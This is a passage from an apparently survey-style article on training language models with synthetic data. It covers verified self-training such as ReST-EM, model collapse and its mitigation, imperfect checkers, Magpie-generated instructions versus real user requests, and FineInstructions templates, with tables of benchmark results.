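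The 1.2 million examples come from far fewer questions, because the teacher answered each question 16 times. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, Guha and colleagues found that collecting 4 or 16 answers per question worked about as well as asking more questions and collecting one answer to each, or slightly better. Wu and colleagues instead found that more tasks worked better. In their tests, 64,000 tasks with one solution each did better than 16,000 tasks with four each, and 8,000 tasks with eight each did worst. Both teams tested programming, so the subject alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

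### What checking the solutions is worth

Verification uses more resources than any other part of the X-Coder pipeline. With 64,000 tasks, student models scored 53.4% when trained on solutions selected by verification and 47.0% when trained on unchecked ones. The 6.4-point difference is probably real, though both scores appear to come from single runs, which can easily be off by two or three points.

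Verifying 200,000 tasks took 1.6 million candidate solutions and about 24 million program runs. These counts seem to leave out work on tasks that the GPT-5 filter later discarded. Writing the solutions probably accounts for most of the expense, because the pipeline keeps only one in eight. At an average of about 17,700 tokens each, 1.6 million solutions come to 28 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for one unchecked solution per task. At the off-peak price that Franzen gives for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the solutions would cost about $17,000 instead of $2,100.

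The 6.4-point gain is roughly what Wu and colleagues got from doubling the number of tasks, which only doubles the number of solutions to write. If generating data is a developer's main expense, more unchecked tasks may be a better use of money. But training is expensive too. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 examples took 220 hours on 128 processors, and a dataset twice the size would take about twice as long, whereas checking improves the data without adding to it. Wu and colleagues also reused the tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the supervised score doesn't capture the tests' full value.

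Ahmad and colleagues got a very different result when they used tests to filter solutions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter student on different selections from 445,618 of R1's solutions to problems that came with official tests.

| Solutions used | Number | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 |
| Only those that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 |
| Only those that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 |

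Removing the wrong solutions lowered the student's score by 7 points, and a student trained only on wrong solutions did better than one trained only on correct ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that the wrong solutions tended to come from harder problems. R1 solves easy problems most of the time, so a set of correct solutions includes many easy problems, which teach the student less. A wrong solution to a hard problem can still contain many pages of sensible reasoning before the bug.

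Filtering did not help Guha and colleagues either. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, had a GPT model check them, and kept 31,600 that passed. A student model trained on those scored 61.4% in mathematics, compared with 64.8% for one trained on a random half of the original 63,200. No filter they tried in any subject was clearly better than keeping every answer, so they left filtering out of the final pipeline.

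These results are compatible with X-Coder's if the effect of checking depends on whether it removes solutions or whole tasks. Wu and colleagues wrote several solutions to each task and kept the best one, and they compared checked and unchecked sets with the same number of tasks. Ahmad and colleagues discarded every solution that failed, which removed most of the hard problems. A developer who can generate several solutions to each task should probably use tests to choose among them, and keep a hard task even when no solution passes.

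## Training on a model's own answers

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher was better at the task than the student, so the student could have gained from the teacher's ability as well as from the amount of data. Toshniwal and colleagues did train one student on its own correct solutions, and it scored almost 8 points below a student with a stronger teacher. Other researchers have studied how far a model can improve by training on its own output, and whether it can then beat a model trained on human-written data.

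### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples it had generated. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, which GPT-3 expanded to 52,445 instructions. GPT-3 then generated inputs and responses for these instructions, for a total of 82,439 examples.

For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote the input first and then the response. In classification tasks, this order produced inputs skewed toward one label. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. For these tasks, the researchers therefore had it generate a label first and then write an input to fit.

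They tested the result on the held-out tasks of Super-Natural Instructions, with only the task definition in the prompt.

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no instruction tuning | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 + 50,000 examples from T0's templated datasets | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 + its own examples | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 + 50,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions | 49.5 |
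| GPT-3 + its own examples and Super-Natural Instructions | 51.6 |

Training on its own output brought GPT-3's ROUGE-L score within a point of that of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human annotations. But the 33-point gain overstates how much GPT-3 learned. Before training, it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, which sharply lowers the score. The prompts used to generate the data prevented this by including worked examples of other tasks. GPT-3 could already do many tasks when a prompt showed it the pattern to follow, and fine-tuning probably taught it to do them without such a prompt. That would also explain why the score on this test leveled off after only a few hundred instructions.

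GPT-3 trained on the human-written data scored almost 10 points higher on that data's own test than GPT-3 trained on data it generated itself, much as in Unnatural Instructions. Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute this to the similar style and formatting of the training and test data. But on 252 new, more practical tasks, such as writing emails and programs, GPT-3 trained on its own data did much better than GPT-3 trained on either human-made set, and produced acceptable responses only 5% less often than InstructGPT. The researchers who wrote these tasks also rated the responses, so they were not neutral judges.

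Ratings on the same 252 tasks improved as the training set grew from the 175 seeds, but almost leveled off after 16,000 instructions. The researchers then had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, rewrite all the responses without changing the instructions or inputs. GPT-3 did 10% better when trained on the rewritten responses. Past 16,000 instructions, improving GPT-3's answers would therefore have helped more than generating more instructions.

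### Keeping only the correct solutions

Self-Instruct filtered out repetitive and malformed examples but did not test whether responses were correct. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind added that test in *Beyond Human Data*. They used PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time, and chose two datasets with answers that a program can check, MATH and the introductory part of APPS. Each MATH problem has a known final answer, and the introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems with test cases. Both datasets also include human-written solutions.

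Each round of the method, which they call ReST-EM, has two steps. The model first writes 32 solutions to every MATH problem, or 64 to every APPS problem, and a program discards those with a wrong final answer or a failed test. The researchers keep at most 10 correct solutions per problem, because easy problems would otherwise dominate the set. They then fine-tune on what is left, by maximizing the average of

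r(x, y) · log p(y | x),

where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The wrong solutions drop out of the sum, so this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones.

The improved model writes the solutions for the next round, but each round fine-tunes the original PaLM 2. Fine-tuning the previous round's model instead, as an earlier method did, led to about the same score on APPS but a considerably lower one on HumanEval, a programming test the model had not been trained for.

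With this method, accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a small PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 points for the largest one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. None of these runs used a stronger teacher.

### Its own solutions against human ones

PaLM 2 also improved more when trained on its own solutions than on the human-written ones, on both datasets. Singh and colleagues report the human-data scores only in charts, but describe the advantage as substantial, especially for the largest model. They admit that the main comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model trained on up to ten of its own solutions to each problem but usually only one human solution.

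They therefore compared the two sources using equal numbers of solutions. They took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which the model had found at least one correct solution, then trained one copy of the model on the human solution to each problem and another on one randomly chosen solution by the model. The copy trained on the model's own solutions still performed better. Using several of the model's solutions per problem and repeating the rounds increased the advantage.

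This is the clearest case so far of synthetic responses beating human ones example for example. In the earlier comparisons on GSM8K and MATH problems, GPT-4's solutions beat human ones by 13 to 18 points, but GPT-4 was a stronger teacher, which could explain the difference. The selection of problems here still slightly favors the model, because it leaves out about 2,500 problems that the model never solved and that have only human solutions.

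The researchers suspect that a model learns better from its own solutions because they resemble the text it already produces. Another of their experiments suggests this can't be the only reason. They trained the small PaLM 2 on solutions by the largest PaLM 2, and with several solutions per problem, the small model did better than it had when trained on its own. The larger model had solved more of the problems, which probably made up for any unfamiliarity in its solutions.

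People still supplied all the problems, final answers and test cases, so the experiment replaced only the worked solutions, the most expensive part of the human data. Just 1,000 MATH problems were enough for a significant gain.

### Later rounds

On MATH, the largest model scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. To test whether the rounds mattered or only the number of solutions, Singh and colleagues had the original model write three times as many solutions and trained on them in one round, which gave 40.3%. The 1.6-point gap between three rounds and one is close to the margin of error for 5,000 test problems, though repeated rounds could plausibly help because an improved model can solve problems that the original could not. Fine-tuning also adds noise. In one experiment, the model did slightly worse with 4,000 problems than with 2,000, which the researchers attributed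 to variation between runs. They could not afford to repeat the runs to measure that variation.

On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with every round, so the model was overfitting to them. APPS has less than a third as many problems as MATH, and new solutions to the same problems did not make up for having fewer problems.

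Li and colleagues found with Xwin-Math that more data mostly made a model more reliable at problems it could already solve within 256 tries. The PaLM 2 results are similar, though the fine-tuned model beat the original at every number of tries, usually by the most with a single try. Fine-tuning also helped when the most common of 64 answers was used, raising the score from 44.0% to 48.8%. The original model's 44.0% was still higher than the 41.9% that the fine-tuned model scored with a single try after three rounds of training. Much of what training added was already present in the original model's output, and a user could get it without training by generating 64 answers and taking the most common.

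### What the checker adds

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own output. What it learns comes from the checker. Suppose the model solves a certain problem x with probability s. Discarding its wrong solutions leaves solutions that follow the distribution

q(y | x) = p(y | x) / s if y is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

A model that learned q perfectly would give every correct solution 1/s times its former probability. The checker has supplied log₂(1/s) bits of information about the problem, which is one bit if the model was right half the time and five bits if it was right once in 32 tries.

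The formula also shows where the method has least to offer. If s is close to 1, there is almost nothing to learn. If s is 1%, a correct solution would teach the model a lot, but the chance of finding one among 32 is only

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%.

This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the model improved most on problems of medium and high difficulty, and less on easy problems and those it had solved less than a quarter of the time.

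Without a checker, the training data follow p, the distribution the model already has. On average, they have nothing to teach it, and the accidents of a finite sample pull it slightly off course. (Generating with little randomness is a partial exception, since it favors answers that were already likely and can make the model more consistent.)

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that can produce correct answers can also identify them. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. When the model gave one answer per matrix, it was correct to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of them. But the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was correct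 for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities did not help to find the correct answers.

They then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model was trained on, was less accurate than the first. Keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

### Model collapse

If each new model trains on unchecked output from the last one, sampling errors accumulate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the result model collapse. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and eventually the models produce text with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

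The disappearance of rare cases needs no flaw in the model. Take a human-written set of 10,000 examples, one of which is a request for a translation into Welsh. Suppose a model learns the proportions exactly and generates 10,000 new examples. On average one of them will involve Welsh, but the chance that none does is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If none of the answers contains Welsh, the next model is never trained on Welsh and can't generate any, so the loss is permanent. If one or two do, the same risk recurs in the next generation.

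The chance fₙ that the line descending from a single example has died out after n generations is approximately exp(fₙ₋₁ − 1), with f₀ = 0. If the original set has k Welsh examples, Welsh disappears only when all k lines have died out, which has probability fₙ to the power k.

| Welsh examples among the original 10,000 | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
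| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Welsh is more likely than not to have disappeared after about 27 generations with ten examples, and after about 290 with a hundred. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) similarly finds that the time until a model stops producing a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text, so this kind of collapse is slow when samples are large.

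Real models also add errors, because they don't learn the proportions exactly. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Over the generations, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. The models increasingly wrote text that the first one would have rated most probable, along with some errors it would never have produced. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, the damage was minor.

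Their procedure probably sped up the decline. The models wrote text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so each generation left out much of the rarer wording even before sampling errors had any effect. More importantly for instruction data, nobody checked the text or added anything new. In *Beyond Human Data*, a program checked every solution against known answers or test cases, so the two results don't contradict each other.

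### Keeping the human data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually discard their old data when they generate more. They trained sequences of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every generation when they replaced the previous data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

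Their explanation uses linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. The first model trains on T real data points, and each later generation adds T synthetic ones with fresh noise. If new data replace old, every generation's noise passes on in full, and after n generations the error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the i-th set makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives. Because the error is squared, its noise counts for 1/i², and the total is

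1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error, however many generations follow.

Accumulated sets are also larger, so the researchers tested whether size alone explained the benefit. They used training sets that grew by the same amounts but were generated entirely by the latest model.

| What each new model trains on | Error after 10 generations (first model = 1) | In the long run |
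|---|---|---|
| T points from the latest model | 10 | grows steadily |
| A growing set from the latest model only | 2.9 | grows slowly, without limit |
| The real data and every synthetic set so far | 1.55 | stays below 1.64 |

The language models behaved the same way. A larger purely synthetic set slowed the decline but did not stop it. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model of language to conclude that training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse, but that a mixture with real data can avoid it if the synthetic part stays below a certain limit.

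Keeping the human data is a good defense against collapse, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) lists several other studies that reached the same conclusion. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later analyses have also argued that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. But in the regression model, the error stays bounded without ever falling below that of the first model, which had only real data, so the synthetic data added afterward are at best harmless. In the language experiment, even the stories that served as real data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

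### How good the checker has to be

Filtering offers more than protection, because it can make the next model better than the last. Few tasks have a perfect checker, however. Feng and colleagues worked out how many mistakes one can make in a simplified setting, a question with two possible answers and unlimited synthetic data. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct answers are in the majority after filtering if

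(1 − p)φ > pψ, or p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The student learns the right rule if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below that threshold, and the opposite rule if it is above. Without a filter, correct and wrong answers are kept at the same rate, so the threshold is 50%. A mediocre checker that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 75%.

The researchers tested this on the eigenvalue task with a checker that kept every correct answer and some wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook its generator when the threshold reached about 0.65, which means the checker could let through 54% of the wrong answers. The researchers call 0.65 close to the generator's error rate, but by their own figures that rate was about 80%. The checker could therefore be much worse than the theory required. The likely reason is that wrong answers to a two-way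 question all agree, while wrong eigenvalues differ and partly cancel out.

More recent work on programming also finds that training can tolerate many random mistakes in the rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solutions that passed. This method is similar to ReST-EM, but it updates the model throughout training instead of in a few large rounds. With random noise in 20% of the rewards, the model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean rewards, and with noise in 30%, it finished within about 2 points.

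Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because more data can't average them out. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a student model whose checker had a consistent bias did best with about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. Extra examples mainly reduced random error at first, but after that they mainly taught the student model the checker's bias more precisely.

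Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed the same effect over many rounds. Their model has to estimate a set of numbers θ* by linear regression, generates data from its current estimate, and retrains on whatever a checker accepts. The checker has its own slightly wrong estimate θ_c and accepts points that are roughly consistent with it:

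|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. In the short run, filtering can reduce the model's error. In the long run, the model's estimate converges to θ_c, whatever the value of r, so a stricter checker with the same bias changes only the speed. A model that starts out further from the truth than its checker will improve, and one that starts out closer will eventually get worse.

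Yi and colleagues started with a model that generates images of handwritten digits, trained on only 500 real pictures. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Retraining without the filter ruined the digits. They also fine-tuned a small language model to summarize news and, as predicted, early gains leveled off or reversed.

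Theory still covers only simple cases. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) assumes error-free checking, as many earlier analyses did, and leaves mistaken or biased checkers to future work. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) uses linear regression to study how strict the check should be, given the model's initial error, when no more real responses are available.

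### When the checker is another model

For summaries, emails and most other everyday requests, no program can check the response, so developers use a model to judge it. A model that writes better responses doesn't necessarily judge them better. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on next. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but choosing those to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing by Llama-2's own probabilities worked better, and the resulting model outperformed the one that had written the summaries. The researchers suggest that this method selects examples that are easy to learn. They also point out that most of the articles were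 new to the model, so it was trained on new human-written text as well as its own summaries.

The best results came from training only on the synthetic summaries closest to the human ones. Training on the closest eighth, about 38,000 summaries, beat training on all 307,000 human summaries. But selecting them required the human summary of every article, so a developer would have to pay for the full human set first.

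*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes self-training by the gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it verifies solutions. On this view, a model can check its own answers as long as it judges better than it writes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a model that both writes and judges answers may amplify its own biases, and calls the quality of the filter a critical bottleneck.

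Meta's "Self-Rewarding Language Models", which Yan summarizes, reports a relatively successful example. Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each new instruction, scored them from 0 to 5, and trained on the preferred and rejected ones. Its win rate rose with each round, with little sign of tapering off. But the model had first trained on 1,775 examples of judging that Meta had derived from human rankings, so its scoring relied partly on human judgment. Because GPT-4 decided the win rates, it is unclear how much of the improvement was in substance and how much was in the style GPT-4 prefers.

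## Human instructions with model-written answers

PaLM 2 improved more when trained on its own solutions than on human-written ones, but people had written the problems. Ma and colleagues used everyday chatbot requests to test whether people need to write the instructions. In their cleanest comparisons, the same model answered human-written and generated instructions, and the researchers trained a student model on each set.

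### Old questions, new answers

The human instructions came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from a free chatbot website. The researchers removed conversations flagged as toxic, kept the first message of each of the rest and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 instructions. Two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, each answered every instruction. The researchers dropped answers longer than 2,000 tokens, assuming the model had started repeating itself, but this removed fewer than a thousand from either set.

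They scored the students on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and science. Each conversation has a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates the replies from 1 to 10. Each student answered the full set five times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

Replacing the answers made a larger difference than replacing the instructions did in any of their experiments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.10 after training on the website's original answers from 2023, and 6.82 after training on Llama-3.1-405B's answers to instructions from the same source. Choosing the best original answer wherever the site had several raised the score only to 4.15. This supports Zheng and colleagues' point that it is worth keeping the prompts so that better models can answer them.

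### Instructions from an empty prompt

The generated instructions came from *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method that needs no seeds, worked examples or request. Chat models process a conversation as one continuous text, in which a marker opens the user's turn, the user's message follows, and another marker opens the assistant's turn. The researchers gave the model only the first marker, and it continued with a user's message, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" They then passed that message back to the model in the usual way, and it wrote an answer. Because the model's output is partly random, each attempt produces a different question.

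It is a little surprising that this works, because supervised fine-tuning usually trains a chat model only to write responses, not instructions. Xu and colleagues found that models trained this way still write good instructions, and suggest that the models implicitly memorize what instructions look like. If so, Magpie partly recovers the private data that companies such as Meta used for fine-tuning, some of which people very likely wrote.

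Each example made with the method cost about a hundredth of a cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about a tenth of a cent with the 70-billion-parameter one. Writing the instructions took only 2% to 3% of the computing time, and writing the answers took the rest. A developer therefore saves almost nothing by downloading free human-written instructions instead of generating synthetic ones, and can choose whichever kind trains the better model.

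The experiments in *Magpie* seem at first to settle that question in favor of generated instructions. *Magpie* compares Llama-3-8B trained on Magpie data with the same model trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a GPT model compares each reply with one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

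| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 652,000 conversations | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| Magpie, 300,000 examples | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own tuning, over 10 million examples | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote WildChat's answers, while the newer Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote Magpie's. The rise from 4.10 to 6.82 in the LMSYS experiment shows how much a newer answering model can help, so we can learn little about the instructions from this comparison.

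The GSM8K column shows a weakness of leaving the topics to the model. More than half of Magpie's instructions ask for information, and few involve mathematics. The researchers could change the questions the model wrote by telling it what kind of assistant it was. Adding 150,000 examples made this way, on mathematics, code and reasoning, raised the GSM8K score to 63.1, still well below the result of Meta's own tuning.

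### The same model answering both

Ma and colleagues removed the difference in answers by using Magpie datasets generated with the same models that had answered their human instructions. They also cut their own datasets to the size of each Magpie dataset, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each.

| Examples | Answers to human instructions | Magpie answers | Score, human instructions | Score, generated instructions |
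|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-405B | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-27B | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-70B | 6.54 | 6.40 |

When the same model writes the answers, human instructions lead by 0.59 and 0.68 points. In the last row they lead by only 0.14, even though the larger Llama model answered them.

The researchers attribute the difference entirely to the instructions, but filtering may also have contributed. They kept only the examples whose answers a model had rated highest, so the 49,052 in the first row are the top 11% of the full set. The Magpie sets had been through similar filters, but not necessarily equally strict ones. In the earlier experiment, filtering raised the Magpie student's AlpacaEval score from 21.7 to 25.1. It probably doesn't explain the whole lead here, because a model trained on the full set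 of Gemma's answers scored 6.40, still 0.58 points above Magpie, though with more than twice as many examples.

MT-Bench is also a small test. The paper gives margins of about 0.1 point, but these reflect only how much a student's score varies when it answers the same 80 questions again. A different set of 80 questions would add more variation. If the difference between two students varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2 points, its average has a standard error of

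2 / √80 ≈ 0.22.

On that assumption, leads of 0.59 and 0.68 are unlikely to be due to chance, but a lead of 0.14 could easily be. The test is also not independent of the human data, because the research group that built MT-Bench also ran the website that collected the instructions. GPT-4's bias toward certain styles is less of a concern than usual, because in the first two rows the same model wrote the answers in both sets.

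These results also show how scores change as the human-instruction sets grow, although the smaller sets are selections. With Llama's answers, the score rises from 6.20 at 49,052 examples to 6.54 at 300,000 and 6.82 at 453,055. With Gemma's answers, it falls from 6.50 at 200,000 to 6.40 at 453,671. Adding about 250,000 real user requests therefore made no measurable difference with Gemma's answers and probably a modest one with Llama's.

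In the Llama results, the score rises by about 0.13 points per doubling between 49,052 and 300,000 examples. At that rate, around 140,000 human instructions would match the 6.40 that Magpie reached with 300,000, so one human instruction is worth roughly two generated ones. This estimate is uncertain because an error of a tenth of a point in Magpie's score could move the ratio to nearly one or nearly four, and because a smaller model wrote Magpie's answers. Still, at a tenth of a cent per generated example, needing twice as many is hardly an obstacle. The experiments stop at 300,000 examples, so they don't show whether more Magpie data would keep helping.

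Ma and colleagues don't test why human instructions work better. A plausible reason is that real users send chatbots strange, badly worded or very specific requests, and a model writing a typical user message will produce few of these.

### An exception with follow-up questions

For the other three students, the researchers compared their full set of answers from Llama-3.1-405B with the strongest Magpie set, which came from Llama-3.1-70B. One of the three was OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI.

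| Student | First reply, human | First reply, generated | Follow-up, human | Follow-up, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.54 | 6.86 | 6.02 | 5.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.39 | 7.23 | 6.13 | 5.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.67 | 6.33 | 6.47 | 4.82 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 7.50 | 7.16 | 5.39 | 6.50 |

Every student model scores higher on first replies when trained on human instructions. On follow-ups, however, OLMo-2 does much worse with them, which lowers its overall average to 6.49, compared with 6.85 with Magpie. Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contains multi-turn conversations while theirs contains only single exchanges, and they consider the lead on first replies sufficient validation.

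That is too generous, because the other three students also trained on single exchanges and still handled follow-ups better than their Magpie counterparts did. OLMo-2 depended more on seeing whole conversations during fine-tuning, perhaps because its pretraining included fewer of them. The exception also shows a drawback of keeping only people's first messages, since real users ask follow-up questions. The size of the advantage of human instructions in this table is also uncertain because a model almost six times larger answered them.

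### Translated instructions

Large collections of real chatbot requests exist mainly in English. To test whether other languages could use them, the researchers translated the instructions into Japanese with DeepL, and the same two models answered in Japanese. On a Japanese version of MT-Bench, four of the five students trained on Gemma's answers beat the versions tuned by the models' own developers. All five also beat students trained on Ja-Self-Instruct, for which GPT-4 wrote both the instructions and the answers. That comparison is less informative because Ja-Self-Instruct has only 52,002 examples and its answers come from an older model.

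The choice of answering model had a surprisingly large effect. Gemma-2-27B scored only about 0.3 points higher than Llama-3.1-405B on the Japanese test, but models fine-tuned on its answers outscored those fine-tuned on Llama's in all five cases, by up to 1.35 points. In English, Llama's answers had worked better.

Fine-tuning on the Japanese examples taught the student models to follow Japanese instructions, but not much about Japan. Swallow is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further pretraining on Japanese text. Ordinary Llama fine-tuned on the Japanese examples did about as well on the Japanese MT-Bench as Swallow fine-tuned on English ones, but it scored lower on Japanese academic tasks. Fine-tuning alone was enough for writing, roleplay and science. Doing well on the humanities questions, which cover Japanese history, finance and manners, required the extra pretraining.

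This fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it already knows. But the design can't rule out a simpler cause, which is that the translated questions came from visitors to an English-language website, who rarely ask about things like how to address a Japanese landlord. Requests from people living in Japan might have taught the student models a little more about such topics, though probably far less than pretraining did.

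### Templates from 18 million queries

The supply of real user requests is limited. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat together contain little more than a million, and a request for help with a particular contract is useful only once. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to get far more use from each request by keeping its form and changing its subject.

The researchers collected queries from chatbot logs, search engines, question forums and existing instruction sets, and a small model replaced the specific parts of each query with a description of what could go there. This produced about 18 million templates, such as "what effects does ... have?", where the gap is marked as a medical or psychological condition. A search program then matched templates to web documents that could fill the gaps and supply an answer. It looked for templates that suited the whole document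 and others that suited each of five sections, so that the questions about a long page would not all be about its opening paragraph.

Another small model filled in the template and answered the resulting instruction by quoting the document. At least 80% of every answer had to be quotation. To save computing, the model wrote only the first and last few words of each excerpt, and a program copied the text in between. A judge model rated the instruction-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4. They got about 1.08 billion pairs from one large web collection.

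These data are partly human-written and partly synthetic. A person wrote the question template, a model adapted it, and most of the words in the answer come from someone who never saw the question. Using existing text makes invented facts less likely, but the answer can still repeat errors from an unreliable source. For example, the template about medical conditions was paired with a mailing-list argument about flossing, and the resulting answer on the effects of diabetes repeats one participant's claims, including the spelling mistakes.

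The variety of the questions also grows slowly. The researchers estimate that the number of templates in use grows as x^0.24, where x is the number of documents, so doubling the documents adds only about 18% more templates (2^0.24 ≈ 1.18). Only 4.3 million of the 18 million templates appear in the billion pairs, and roughly half of the instructions use templates from a single collection of search-engine questions.

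### Token for token against ordinary pretraining

With so many examples, Patel and colleagues could train a model on instruction pairs from the start, without ordinary pretraining. They trained separate 1.8-billion-parameter models on web documents, on pairs made from the same documents, and on the output of earlier methods for rewriting web text. Within each comparison, every model was trained on the same number of tokens. MixEval combines questions from academic tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the FineInstructions model's replies to the other model's.

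| Training text | MixEval | Harder MixEval | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens: ordinary documents | 17.8 | 14.0 | 73.6% |
| 23 billion tokens: earlier instruction method | 19.8 | 16.7 | 68.2% |
| 23 billion tokens: FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | |
| 300 billion tokens: ordinary documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 63.6% |
| 300 billion tokens: generated questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 76.1% |
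| 300 billion tokens: FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | |

FineInstructions wins every comparison, but its lead over ordinary documents on MixEval shrinks from 13.9 points to 9.0 in the larger experiment. With 13 times as much text, ordinary pretraining gained 6.2 points and FineInstructions gained 1.3. The two experiments used different web collections, and the smaller one went through its text four times, so the difference in gains is only suggestive. It is consistent with much of the benefit coming from learning how to answer a question, which takes relatively little data.

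A model trained only on web pages is at a disadvantage on a question-answering test. Developers normally fix this with a short round of instruction tuning, but no baseline model had one. The researchers reply that the earlier rewriting methods also train on questions and answers, and still do worse. But many questions from those methods make sense only beside the source text, such as "What club does Helen like?", so they give a model little practice in answering from memory. The experiment is good evidence for using realistic, self-contained questions, but it doesn't show whether the templates had to come from people.

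Training on the same number of tokens also doesn't mean using the same amount of compute, because the FineInstructions model needed other models to match, fill and judge its training examples. The researchers concede that a model with ordinary pretraining would probably predict web text better.

### What people contribute in practice

Published training recipes mix all these kinds of data. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, has about 939,000 fine-tuning examples. People wrote or edited both the instructions and the answers in roughly 117,000 of them, most from the multilingual Aya collection. Another 90,000 come from older language datasets put into templates, and 100,000 are WildChat requests with GPT-4's answers. Models wrote both the instructions and the answers in about 285,000 more, mainly mathematics problems written from the point of view of an invented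 person. The official fine-tuned version of OLMo-2 used a similar recipe and scored 5.92 in the test by Ma and colleagues, below the 6.49 that OLMo-2 scored when fine-tuned on LMSYS prompts with new answers.

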